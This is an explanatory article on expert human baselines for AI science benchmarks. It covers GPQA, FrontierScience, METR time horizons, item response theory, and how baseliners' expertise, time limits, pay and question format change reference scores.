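# Expert human baselines for evaluating AI on scientific tasks

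## What does a model's score on a scientific test mean without a human reference point?

An expert human baseline is the score that qualified people reach on the same tasks as an AI model, under stated conditions. Researchers who test language models on biology, chemistry or physics collect these baselines because a model's score, usually a percentage, has no fixed meaning on its own. A score of 40% on a school exam is normally poor, and teachers know this because thousands of pupils have taken similar exams. People who write tests for AI models rarely have that history. They often make the questions as hard as they can, and sometimes no human has attempted them.

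Such a test is called a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a fixed method of scoring. A simple program can score multiple-choice items. Free-text items need a rubric, written guidance on what a good answer contains and how many points each part earns. Experts cannot read every answer from every model, so evaluators often have a second language model, called an autograder, apply the rubric, and then check a sample of its marks. A guide to writing open-ended questions from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes having human experts grade about 50 answers per question set when a new system arrives, to check whether the autograder's marks still match theirs. Baseliners are the people who attempt a benchmark so that researchers can compute a baseline. An unaided expert works without an AI model but may use web search, and a novice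 has little or no training in the field.

Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in model reports or system cards. Some tests cover capabilities that could help a person cause harm. For these, a developer may set an indicator threshold, a score that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. Developers often take that score from an expert baseline. Governments also test models. AISI had examined more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Independent evaluators run tests too. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a week of testing in April 2026 by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and separate tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

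All of these bodies have to turn a percentage into a judgement, such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warn that raw scores "cannot be interpreted in isolation". They give the example of a model that scores 60% on a benchmark, where a reader can't tell from the score alone how worried to be.

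### One score on three tests

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 40% on each of three biology tests that ask what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. The actual expert reference scores are 36% on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, and 54% on OpenAI's open-ended version of the ProtocolQA test.

On TroubleshootingBench, the model scored 40%, above OpenAI's human baseline, which is the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs. The model therefore outscored most of the scientists who took the test, but 12 is a small sample, so it may not outscore most scientists of that kind. The test also has only 156 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error (the typical error from using these questions rather than others like them) of about four percentage points, roughly the size of the model's lead. The true error is probably larger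 because the questions come in groups of three, each about one procedure.

The model scores slightly below a reference of 44%. The gap is again about four points, and it deserves as much caution as a lead of that size. If 44% is the experts' average, some of them may well have scored below 40%. It is fair to say that the model performed close to the experts' level on these questions, but not that it did worse than a particular expert.

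The model's 14-point shortfall on ProtocolQA is harder to attribute to chance, since the standard error on the test's 108 questions is just under five points. But OpenAI describes the human reference score of 54% as a consensus baseline from 19 scientists, and people who pool their answers usually do better than the average member of their group. The model may therefore do as well as a single scientist even though it scored below the consensus.

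Without the three reference scores, a reader would know only that the model scored 40% on each test. That score looks weak against full marks but better than most specialists' when compared with the 36% reference score. The score alone doesn't show which reading is right, and full marks are a poor yardstick, since PhD-level experts reached only 38% and 48% on AISI's broader biology and chemistry sets. The reference scores also don't rank the tests by difficulty. They summarise human performance in different ways (a high percentile, an apparent average and a consensus), so the test with the highest reference score need not be the easiest.

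Model reports often omit this information. McCaslin and colleagues point to reports that give no human comparison where one would be highly relevant, and to claims of scores "above human average" made without specifying who the humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences.

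### What other reference points leave unanswered

Without experts, an evaluator can use several cheaper comparisons, the cheapest of which is with chance. Blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores 25% on average, so a score of 40% on a long test of that kind reflects some knowledge. On free-text questions, guessing scores close to zero, so beating it means little. Neither comparison shows how much a specialist knows.

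Comparing a model with its predecessors shows how much scores have changed. On OpenAI's test of general biochemistry, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, against 30.97% for its predecessor GPT-5.4. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a jump of 30 points would call for further investigation, so this increase did not require it. The comparison is a sensible check on a single release, but it doesn't show how capable the model is in absolute terms, and it can miss gains that accumulate across releases. Three successive models could each gain 20 points and take the score from 32% to 92% without triggering the rule. McCaslin and colleagues call this problem "ratcheting". As the comparison models become more capable, a worrying level of competence comes to look ordinary. They prefer to compare models with humans partly because human performance changes much less from year to year.

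Novices with web search represent ordinary users who have no AI model. AISI suggests using novices under time pressure for this purpose, and experts with ample time and web access as something like an upper bound on human ability. A model that beats the novices provides something they could not quickly find themselves. This doesn't show how close the model comes to a specialist, since models scoring 10% and 60% on a hard test would both beat novices who score 5%.

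Finally, a developer can set a pass mark by judgement. On a protein-prediction task, OpenAI chose 50% correct as the level of concern, arguing that errors compound over a long project, so only a fairly high success rate at each step would change what a person could achieve. This is a reasonable argument about projects, but it doesn't account for how specialists score on the task. If they seldom reach 50%, a model could outperform them all and still fall below the mark. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a more systematic version, in which a panel of experts settles on thresholds over several rounds of estimates (a Delphi process). This still doesn't measure how the experts would score, and McCaslin and colleagues regard the result as harder to interpret than a human baseline.

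### FrontierScience, a benchmark without a human score

FrontierScience, a prominent recent benchmark, shows why the missing human comparison matters. OpenAI announced it in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks*, and *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. The public version has an Olympiad set of 100 short-answer problems, written by former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads, and a Research set of 60 open-ended problems, written by doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors. Each Research problem is meant to resemble a piece of real research and to take at least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades each Research answer against a 10-point rubric, and an answer counts as correct if it earns at least seven points.

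GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the paper overall, scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. OpenAI concluded that current models can support the structured parts of research, while significant work remains on open-ended thinking. That may be true, but Wang and colleagues say they did no human baselining and leave it to future work. They add that the questions are so specialised that a useful human baseline may require experts from each speciality and a consensus among them.

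The lack of an expert baseline is striking because the same paper opens with GPQA, an older benchmark that has one. Experts scored 70% on GPQA, while GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, so readers can see that the models went from well below the experts to well above them. There is no expert score to compare with the 25% on FrontierScience's Research set. Scientists in the right speciality might score 80%, which would put the models far behind, or 20%, which would put them slightly ahead.

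The lower figure is more plausible than it sounds. A rubric gives marks for the particular points its author had in mind, so a competent colleague who answers the question differently, or leaves out what seems too obvious to write down, loses marks. OpenAI also discarded or substantially rewrote Research questions on which its internal models scored highly, so a low score for its models is partly a result of how the questions were selected. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the benchmark against OpenAI's models relative to others.

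Some features of the benchmark could be mistaken for human reference points. At least two other experts reviewed each Research problem, but they read it together with the solution and the rubric, which is very different from trying to solve it without them. The three to five hours are a design target, not a measured time. The Olympiad problems are supposed to be at least as hard as those at international competitions, but no contestants took this set, so a score of 77% cannot be converted into a medal.

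Without a human reference point, scores can only be used to compare models with each other. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed launch scores on the FrontierScience Research set of 18% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% for Grok 4 and under 1% for the older GPT-4o. By May 2026 the best entry in Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* was 33.4%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro. Wizwand is an aggregator, and scores from different sources may reflect different test conditions. GPT-5.2's score rose from 18% to 25% when OpenAI let it reason for longer. Even if the rise to 33% is entirely real, it would take a proper baseline study to determine whether the models have passed human specialists or are still far behind them.

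### Three questions that a score can seem to answer

Readers tend to draw conclusions from a score like 25% or 77% about how hard the task is, whether the model beats an expert at it, and whether the model would help a person more than an expert would. Each conclusion requires different evidence.

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how well a model will do it compared with them. Writing a detailed laboratory protocol takes an expert several hours, and AISI found that models produce one in seconds. Designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that laboratories use routinely, is also slow and specialised work for a person, but the models AISI had tested up to October 2025 still struggled to complete it from start to finish. A model can also outperform experts on a task that isn't hard. A pocket calculator beats any mathematician at long division, and a model may likewise beat biologists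 on questions that mainly test recall of obscure facts.

Even if a model outscores the experts, we still don't know how useful it would be to someone else. On a benchmark, the model receives a well-formed question and an autograder checks its answer against a rubric, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, tell good advice from bad, and carry the advice out by hand. AISI notes that knowledge alone is far from sufficient to match the support that PhD researchers give in a laboratory, and acknowledges in its guide to question-writing that evaluators may need further evidence on whether expert-level instructions help people with a real task. A model that scores below the experts might also help more than they do, because it answers immediately and at any hour, while a busy specialist may have only a few minutes to spare.

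To measure how much a model helps people, researchers have to give people access to it and compare their results with those of similar people without access. The improvement is called uplift. In one AISI study, non-experts who used models to write a laboratory protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the model group's success rate would be about 54%. The result is direct evidence of uplift over web search, but it does not show whether a model helps more than a human expert, because neither group had an expert to ask.

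## How do human results show how difficult a task is?

An expert score for a whole test doesn't show which of its tasks are hard, or for whom. Researchers use human results to measure this in four main ways: comparing specialists with capable people from other fields, grading tasks by the training a person would need, timing an expert at work, or fitting a statistical scale to everyone's answers at once. When they apply the results to AI models, they usually assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. This assumption holds well enough to be useful in some fields but fails badly in others.

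### GPQA and the gap between experts and other skilled people

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is the best-known test built around such a gap. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its design. Domain experts wrote 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts, who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field, then tried to answer them, as did highly skilled people from other fields. The non-experts could search the web freely and spent over half an hour on average. For the benchmark as a whole, the experts scored 65%, or 74% after a correction for mistakes found in retrospect, and the non-experts scored 34%.

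A large gap between the two groups suggests that the answers depend on training that half an hour of searching can't replace. If both groups had done badly, the questions might have been obscure, ambiguous or wrong, and if both had done well, a web search would have been enough to answer them.

The gap in knowledge between experts and non-experts is also wider than the gap in their scores, because guessing raises the lower score more. Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess the rest blindly among four options. Their score is then k + (1 − k)/4. Under this simple model, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts 12%, a gap of 41 points instead of 31.

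Recent model scores on GPQA are mostly for its Diamond subset of 198 questions. A question entered this subset only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. This rule raises the expert score and lowers the non-expert score. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores on many benchmarks, lists 81.2% for the original experts on Diamond and 21.9% for the non-experts. The non-experts had or were pursuing doctorates, but they scored below the 25% expected from guessing because the subset was selected for questions that most of them got wrong.

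In 2024 OpenAI recruited new PhD-level experts to answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, which OpenAI quotes as the 70% expert baseline. This is the fairest human score to compare with a model's, because these experts had no part in choosing the questions. It may still be higher than experts would score on unselected questions, since two specialists had already agreed on each Diamond answer.

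| Who answered | Set of questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | GPQA as a whole | 65% (74% corrected) |
| Skilled non-experts | GPQA as a whole | 34% |
| Original experts | Diamond | 81.2% |
| Skilled non-experts | Diamond | 21.9% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% |

These figures are easy to mix up. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, which many readers use to compare models, attributes the 65% and 34% to the 198 Diamond questions. A model that scored 67% on Diamond would therefore appear to beat the experts, even though it scored lower than the experts OpenAI tested.

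OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, the first model to outscore the company's experts. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3% overall, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Physics was the only subject in which it beat the experts' overall score. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was better only at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

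Two years later the test no longer separates strong models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page shows a top score of 95.45% on 1 September 2026, or about nine wrong answers out of 198, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had experts review the Diamond questions and marked seven as unreliable because the experts disagreed with the original authors. The top model may not have missed those seven, but the test clearly has little left to measure. The gap between experts and non-experts still reflects what people need to know to answer the questions, but not what current models find difficult.

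### Levels of training

Comparing two groups gives only two levels of difficulty, so evaluators who want more can grade each task by the training or experience a person would need to complete it. AISI sorts its cybersecurity tasks this way into four levels, from novice to expert. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years. Models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks.

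Such difficulty levels are popular in policy documents because readers can understand them without knowing anything about the tasks. But a level is usually someone's judgement about who could do the work. To check it, evaluators would have to recruit people at each level and see whether success rates rise at the expected level. GPQA did this with two groups, but a scale with four levels would need at least four groups.

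Difficulty also doesn't rise in proportion to the years of experience a task calls for. A task that calls for ten years may only involve a situation that practitioners rarely meet, and a model may have read about that situation many times. The same credential can cover very different training. For its biology and chemistry questions, AISI groups PhD holders with "equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may have spent little of that time in a laboratory.

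### The time an expert takes

Working time gives a finer scale of difficulty, in a familiar unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses it to define a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the team worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the results apply to laboratory science only by analogy.

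METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. It keeps the successful attempts and takes their geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

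P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (released in 2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (released in 2025). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

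A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours tends to complete some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Knowing how long a task takes humans is therefore not enough to tell which two-hour tasks the model will complete.

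METR bases its human times only on successful attempts. If one person finishes in two hours while two others give up after six, METR records two hours. Kwa and colleagues accept that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are. On the two longer groups of tasks in the 2025 paper, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. They defend the rule by arguing that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded moving on quickly. They calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves, though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The time horizon for o3 was longer, at 110 minutes, but this doesn't show that o3 was already better than the professionals.

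Many of the times are also estimates. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated 21 of the 169 times, using informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times in the larger set are expert estimates because valid measurements were missing. The estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, where a single measurement costs a day or more of a specialist's pay. As of January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

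Those 31 tasks matter most for the strongest models, which complete nearly everything shorter. If the estimators had judged the long tasks to take twice as long as they really do, the best models' horizons would also be too long, perhaps by a similar factor. Running the models more often wouldn't reveal the error. AISI relies even more heavily on estimates. It used expert estimates of how long cyber tasks take to find that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months.

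Even a measured completion time depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real problems from METR's own software to the people who maintain it and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The experiment was small, but the result makes sense because a model also starts without background on the project. Biologists would recognise the difference between someone who has run a procedure for years and an equally qualified colleague who is seeing it for the first time.

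### Item response theory

METR's curve takes human time as the difficulty of a task. Item response theory, which comes from the study of human tests, instead infers difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Its standard formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(correct) is the chance that a particular person or model answers a particular item correctly. θ (theta) is the ability of that person or model, and b is the difficulty of the item. Both are on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other. The term exp is the exponential function, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the item separates abilities just below b from those just above it.

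Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, the chance is 73% for someone one unit above the item's difficulty and 27% for someone one unit below it. With a = 2, those chances are 88% and 12%, so the item separates the two people much better.

An invented example shows how this places people and models on one scale. Suppose two sets of biology items all have a = 1, and the items within each set are equally difficult. Only differences on the scale matter, so the analyst can put the easier set at b = 0.

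Expert A takes both sets and scores 73% on the easier one. That score puts A one unit above the easier set's difficulty, so A's ability is 1. A scores 27% on the harder set, which puts A one unit below its difficulty, so the harder set's difficulty is b = 2. Expert B takes only the harder set and scores 50%, so B's ability is also 2. The model takes only the easier set and scores 82%, so its ability is θ = ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5.

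| | Easier set (b = 0) | Harder set (b = 2) | Ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 73% | 27% | 1.0 |
| Expert B | 88% (predicted) | 50% | 2.0 |
| Model | 82% | 38% (predicted) | 1.5 |

The model is halfway between the two experts, although it shared no test with Expert B. Expert A's results link the two sets. This makes the method attractive, because specialists rarely have time to take every test.

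Comparing the model's predicted score on the harder set with its actual score would also test the method. If the model scored 70%, no single value of θ would fit both of its results. The set would be harder than the first for expert A but hardly harder for the model, so the value 1.5 would not describe its difficulty for both.

Estimating difficulty in practice takes many answers. With twelve experts answering each item, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 14 percentage points, far too large to rank items finely. Multiple-choice items also need an adjustment, because the formula lets the chance of success fall to zero, while guessing among four options keeps it near 25%. Models can easily take any number of tests, so most of the answers in AI research come from models. The resulting estimates therefore measure difficulty for models, even in reports whose later discussion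 is about people.

### Human groups on Epoch's scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, applied a formula of this kind to whole benchmarks instead of single items. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the strongest models gained about 0.55 units a year. Epoch's published index rescales these values, so its numbers are quite different.

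Most readers can't interpret a capability of 2.65, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to relate the scale to human performance. It took human scores from the literature, sorted them into groups, and fitted them together with the models' scores, treating each group as another model.

| Group | Position | Human scores listed for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Crowd workers on MMLU (34.5%) and ScienceQA (88.4%); a human reference score on TriviaQA (79.7%) |
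| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Non-experts on GPQA Diamond (21.9%); educated annotators on GSM8K (96.8%); one PhD student on MATH (40%); students on OSWorld (72.4%) |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Two groups on GPQA Diamond (81.2% and 69.7%); an estimate by MMLU's authors (89.8%) |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams on FrontierMath (35% solved between them); agreement among experts on PRBench Finance (79.6%) |
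| Top performer | 4.53 | The top player on GeoBench (90%); an olympiad gold medallist on MATH (90%) |

MMLU, ScienceQA and TriviaQA mostly test academic and general knowledge, GSM8K, MATH and FrontierMath test mathematics, and OSWorld tests computer use. The Lab concluded from these positions that the best models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the domain expert in 2025. It placed GPT-5 just below the committee of experts and forecast that models would match the top performers around October 2027.

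The order of the groups is sensible, but their exact positions are not very reliable. The domain expert's 2.54 depends on three figures. Two of them come from the same 198 questions, and one of those two is too high because of how GPQA's makers chose the questions. The third is an estimate rather than a measurement. The top performer's 4.53 is based on two exceptional people taking unrelated tests. The Lab calls the shortage of human data its most immediate problem.

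The choice of benchmarks matters even more. The Lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, keeping mainly technical and scientific tests on which difficulty for people and difficulty for models are reasonably similar. When it included all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert, which is an absurd ranking of people's abilities.

Part of the reason is missing data. The average people ranked high because they had scored well on common-sense tests that were hard for earlier models, while the skilled generalists had mostly taken hard science tests. When the Lab filled the gaps with invented but plausible scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, who still ranked higher than seemed right. Experts would presumably do well on common-sense tests too, and would rise in the ranking if they took them.

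The removal is defensible, but the Lab chose the remaining 30 benchmarks partly because human and model difficulty agreed on them, so the final scale can't serve as evidence that the two agree. The Lab also dropped the kind of task on which people had done best relative to models, which probably makes the models look closer to experts than they would on the full set. "Models passed domain experts in 2025" is a rough claim about well-defined technical tests, not about everything a domain expert can do.

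### When human difficulty and model difficulty diverge

METR's data provide a more direct test of whether tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the relationship was strong (R² = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit). Nguyen and Fithian then used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI models and compared it with the time people took. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, from seconds to many hours.

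For tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, however, human completion time predicted almost nothing about how hard the task was for the models. A 25-minute task was about as hard for them as a three-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

The human measurements may be part of the reason. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of their baseliners and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Completion times for such short tasks therefore partly reflect this overhead.

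The flat stretch affects some published figures. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR considered letting a task's difficulty for models differ from the time it takes humans, and judged it fairly unlikely that this would move the horizons outside their confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian found that it did move them outside those intervals for some of the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But after rescaling, abilities estimated without any conversion into human time were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's data therefore seem to give a reliable ranking of models, but converting that ranking into hours of human work is less reliable.

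In other kinds of work, the time a task takes people is only weakly related to whether AI models succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to use time horizons for video understanding and a 2026 study of a broad range of tasks from the labour market. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics are quick for people but hard for AI systems, and that AI systems need very little time for some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

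Some of these mismatches are deliberate. HellaSwag, an older test of everyday common sense, kept the questions that the best models of the day got wrong. Five crowd workers voting together scored 95.6% on it. The test was hard for models only until better ones arrived.

The problems from METR's own software suggest why people and models struggle with different things. The one that took a maintainer five minutes required adding simple comments to ten files, and the models of the time failed it in all 30 attempts. Unfamiliar tools or statistical methods often slowed the contractors, while the models knew these but got lost in the larger project. Training and experience remove many of the obstacles that slow people down, so difficulty ratings based on human time or training will tend to be high for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, which large language models already have.

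A human difficulty rating is still useful after it stops predicting what models can do, because it describes the time and expertise a person would need without a model. If a task takes a trained biologist eight hours, or only people with ten years of experience can do it, a model that does it reliably removes an obstacle for everyone else, even if the task is easy for the model. For a government worried about misuse, or a laboratory deciding where to use a model, the difficulty for people may matter more than the difficulty for models.

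A model's success on a task rated at ten years of experience is weak evidence that it will manage one rated at a single year, so evaluators have to test the easier task as well. A person who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can be trusted with easier chemistry, and almost certainly with ordinary common sense, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab notes that models routinely break this pattern.

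## Who should be tested, and under what conditions?

Experts' scores on a test depend on who the experts are, what they may look up, how long they have, how they must answer and how much they are paid. The baseline can also change by more than 20 points depending on whether it uses the experts' median score or the score of their majority answers.

AISI recommends agreeing on the type of baseline in detail with the people who will use the results. They have to decide whether a model that beats the baseline would worry them, and a minister may feel differently about a model that beats students working under time pressure than about one that beats professors given a week.

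McCaslin and colleagues warn that experts who lack time, tools or motivation produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A baseline from an unusually strong group makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

### Qualifications and specialism

In most biology baselines, an expert is someone with a PhD in a relevant field and often a minimum amount of practical experience. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests whether language models can use protein-design software, recruited 11 people with a PhD or at least five years of equivalent experience. It gave preference to people who had used such software themselves, but only seven of the 11 had, so the baseline combines experienced users with people who were qualified but had less practice.

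The word "expert" can cover an even wider range. *SciPredict* (2026) recruited baseliners to predict the outcomes of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, and about a quarter of them had no doctorate. But it matched each person's field to the subfield of the questions, which may matter more than the degree, because a chemist with a PhD is close to a layperson on many questions in virology.

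*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* offers some evidence on how much it helps to match experts closely to questions. In its BrainBench test, 171 neuroscience experts had to pick the genuine one of two versions of a research abstract, and they were right 63.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 66.2% when only the fifth of people who rated their own expertise highest on each item were counted. Under the same guessing model as for GPQA, but with two options instead of four, the share of answers that people knew rises from about 27% to 32%. This is a surprisingly small gain, perhaps because people judge their own expertise poorly.

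Money also limits who takes part. Igor Ivanov's BioLP-bench, a test of understanding laboratory protocols, used graduate students because its budget was small, and they reportedly scored 38%. LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology tests that Jon Laurent and colleagues published in 2024, used PhD-level scientists, who reportedly scored 79% on its protocol questions (ProtocolQA). OpenAI's o1-preview scored 36% on BioLP-bench and 81% on ProtocolQA, so it seemed about level with graduate students on the first and PhD-level scientists on the second. More senior scientists might have scored well above it on BioLP-bench, but the graduate students' 38% doesn't show by how much. The 41-point difference between the human scores doesn't measure the effect of a doctorate either, because the questions also differ.

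McCaslin and colleagues want model reports to state how many baseliners took part, their fields and experience, and how the evaluators found them. They also want reports to disclose likely sources of bias, such as drawing every expert from one research group. Experts who trained together may share habits at the bench, in which case a dozen of them provide less information than a dozen from different groups would.

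### Web access, time and the ban on AI help

Scientists look things up when they work, so a closed-book baseline tends to understate what they can do. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* let its experts search the web and gave them a command line and a cloud computer with protein-design software preinstalled. The experts received the same instructions as the model, reformatted to be easier for people to read.

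Web access can also spoil a test. The ProtocolQA questions introduce errors into published protocols, so anyone who finds the original online can spot the error by comparing the two versions. The OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore blocked models from certain websites, including a large public collection of protocols. For a fair baseline, human participants must be blocked from the same sites.

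The right time limit depends on what the baseline is for. Giving people only the few minutes a model may need would mostly measure how fast they type. McCaslin and colleagues suggest, in many cases, matching the conditions of the people whose misuse the evaluation is about, who may have weeks. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* allowed one, four and two hours for its three tasks on its own experts' advice, and asked baseliners afterwards how much time pressure they had felt. In a hypothetical example of good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues base an eight-hour limit on a pilot with three experts who are not in the baseline itself. A pilot is safer than expert advice because people who know a task well tend to underestimate how long it takes others. For instance, the maintainers of METR's software were far faster than its outside contractors.

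Nearly every recent baseline study also forbids help from AI models, since otherwise the human score partly measures the model. Secret use can raise the score if the model is better than the expert, or lower it if the expert trusts bad advice. The ban is harder to follow than it was a few years ago, because ordinary search engines now show AI-generated answers above the results. The ABLE baseliners had to install browser extensions that hide these answers.

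Checking whether experts used AI is harder still when they work from home. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) used screenshots from a freelancing platform and compared submissions with answers written by models. Screenshots don't show what an expert does on a second device, and the comparison may miss a careful paraphrase. It can also flag honest experts, since two correct answers to a narrow question often look alike. Supervising experts in person would solve most of these problems, but it costs more and fewer specialists would agree to come.

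### Pay and effort

Paying people for correct answers does not always make them try. AISI paid baseliners a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, and found that some people typed a short wrong answer and moved on when a question seemed too hard.

A bonus for correct answers can be too small to make up for the time a hard question takes. Suppose each answer pays £5, plus £10 if it is correct. A hard question takes half an hour of work and gives a 30% chance of success, so its expected pay is £8, or £16 an hour. A careless answer takes one minute and pays £5. The expected bonus is smallest on hard questions, where evaluators most need people to persist. If people give up on those questions, the baseline comes out too low, and a model can wrongly seem to outperform experts.

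Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) paid participants with technical backgrounds $50 an hour for tasks that involved coding, and others $28. But it also rewards slowness and gives participants no reason to be accurate. McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheme that combines an hourly rate with bonuses for total scores above 60%, 70% and 80%. Careless answers then put the bonus at risk, though someone who expects to score 40% however hard they try still has little to gain.

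AISI found that working with people it had known for a long time helped somewhat. Before large experiments, it also asks colleagues how they would take the money without doing the work, then adjusts the payment scheme. Asking takes little effort and would probably have exposed the problem with the bonus.

Evaluators can also remove people who didn't try. BrainBench began with 202 participants and dropped 31 who failed checks on their expertise or engagement. Such checks have to be independent of the score, because excluding people for doing badly automatically raises the baseline.

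### The format of the questions

Multiple-choice questions are easier than open questions for people as well as models, because the options remind them of the answer or let them rule out the alternatives. PhD-level scientists reportedly scored 79% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. When OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to short-answer format, its own experts' median score was 42%. With four options per question, guessing would account for only about seven points of this 37-point gap. Seeing the right answer on the page probably helps much more. But OpenAI used different experts and perhaps different conditions, so the whole gap can't be attributed to format.

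On a virology test from SecureBio, an easier question format hid a real difference between two models. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% when they had to pick the single correct option, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when they had to identify every correct option.

Human scores fall as well. OpenAI gives an average human baseline of 40% on the multiple-choice version it uses, while Wallace and colleagues quote an average expert score of 22% on the version with several correct options. Measured against these averages, o1's lead over people shrinks from 19 points to 13 in the harder format, while o3's grows from 19 to 22. These changes are approximate because the two versions don't contain exactly the same questions, but they are a good reason not to compare a model's score in one format with a human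 score in another.

That mistake is easy to make. The same comparison of model reports added expert scores to a Google chart of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, to show how much clearer the chart is with them. For the virology test, the expert score came from the harder format and Gemini's from the easier one, as a note under the chart acknowledges, so the revised chart exaggerates Gemini's advantage on that test.

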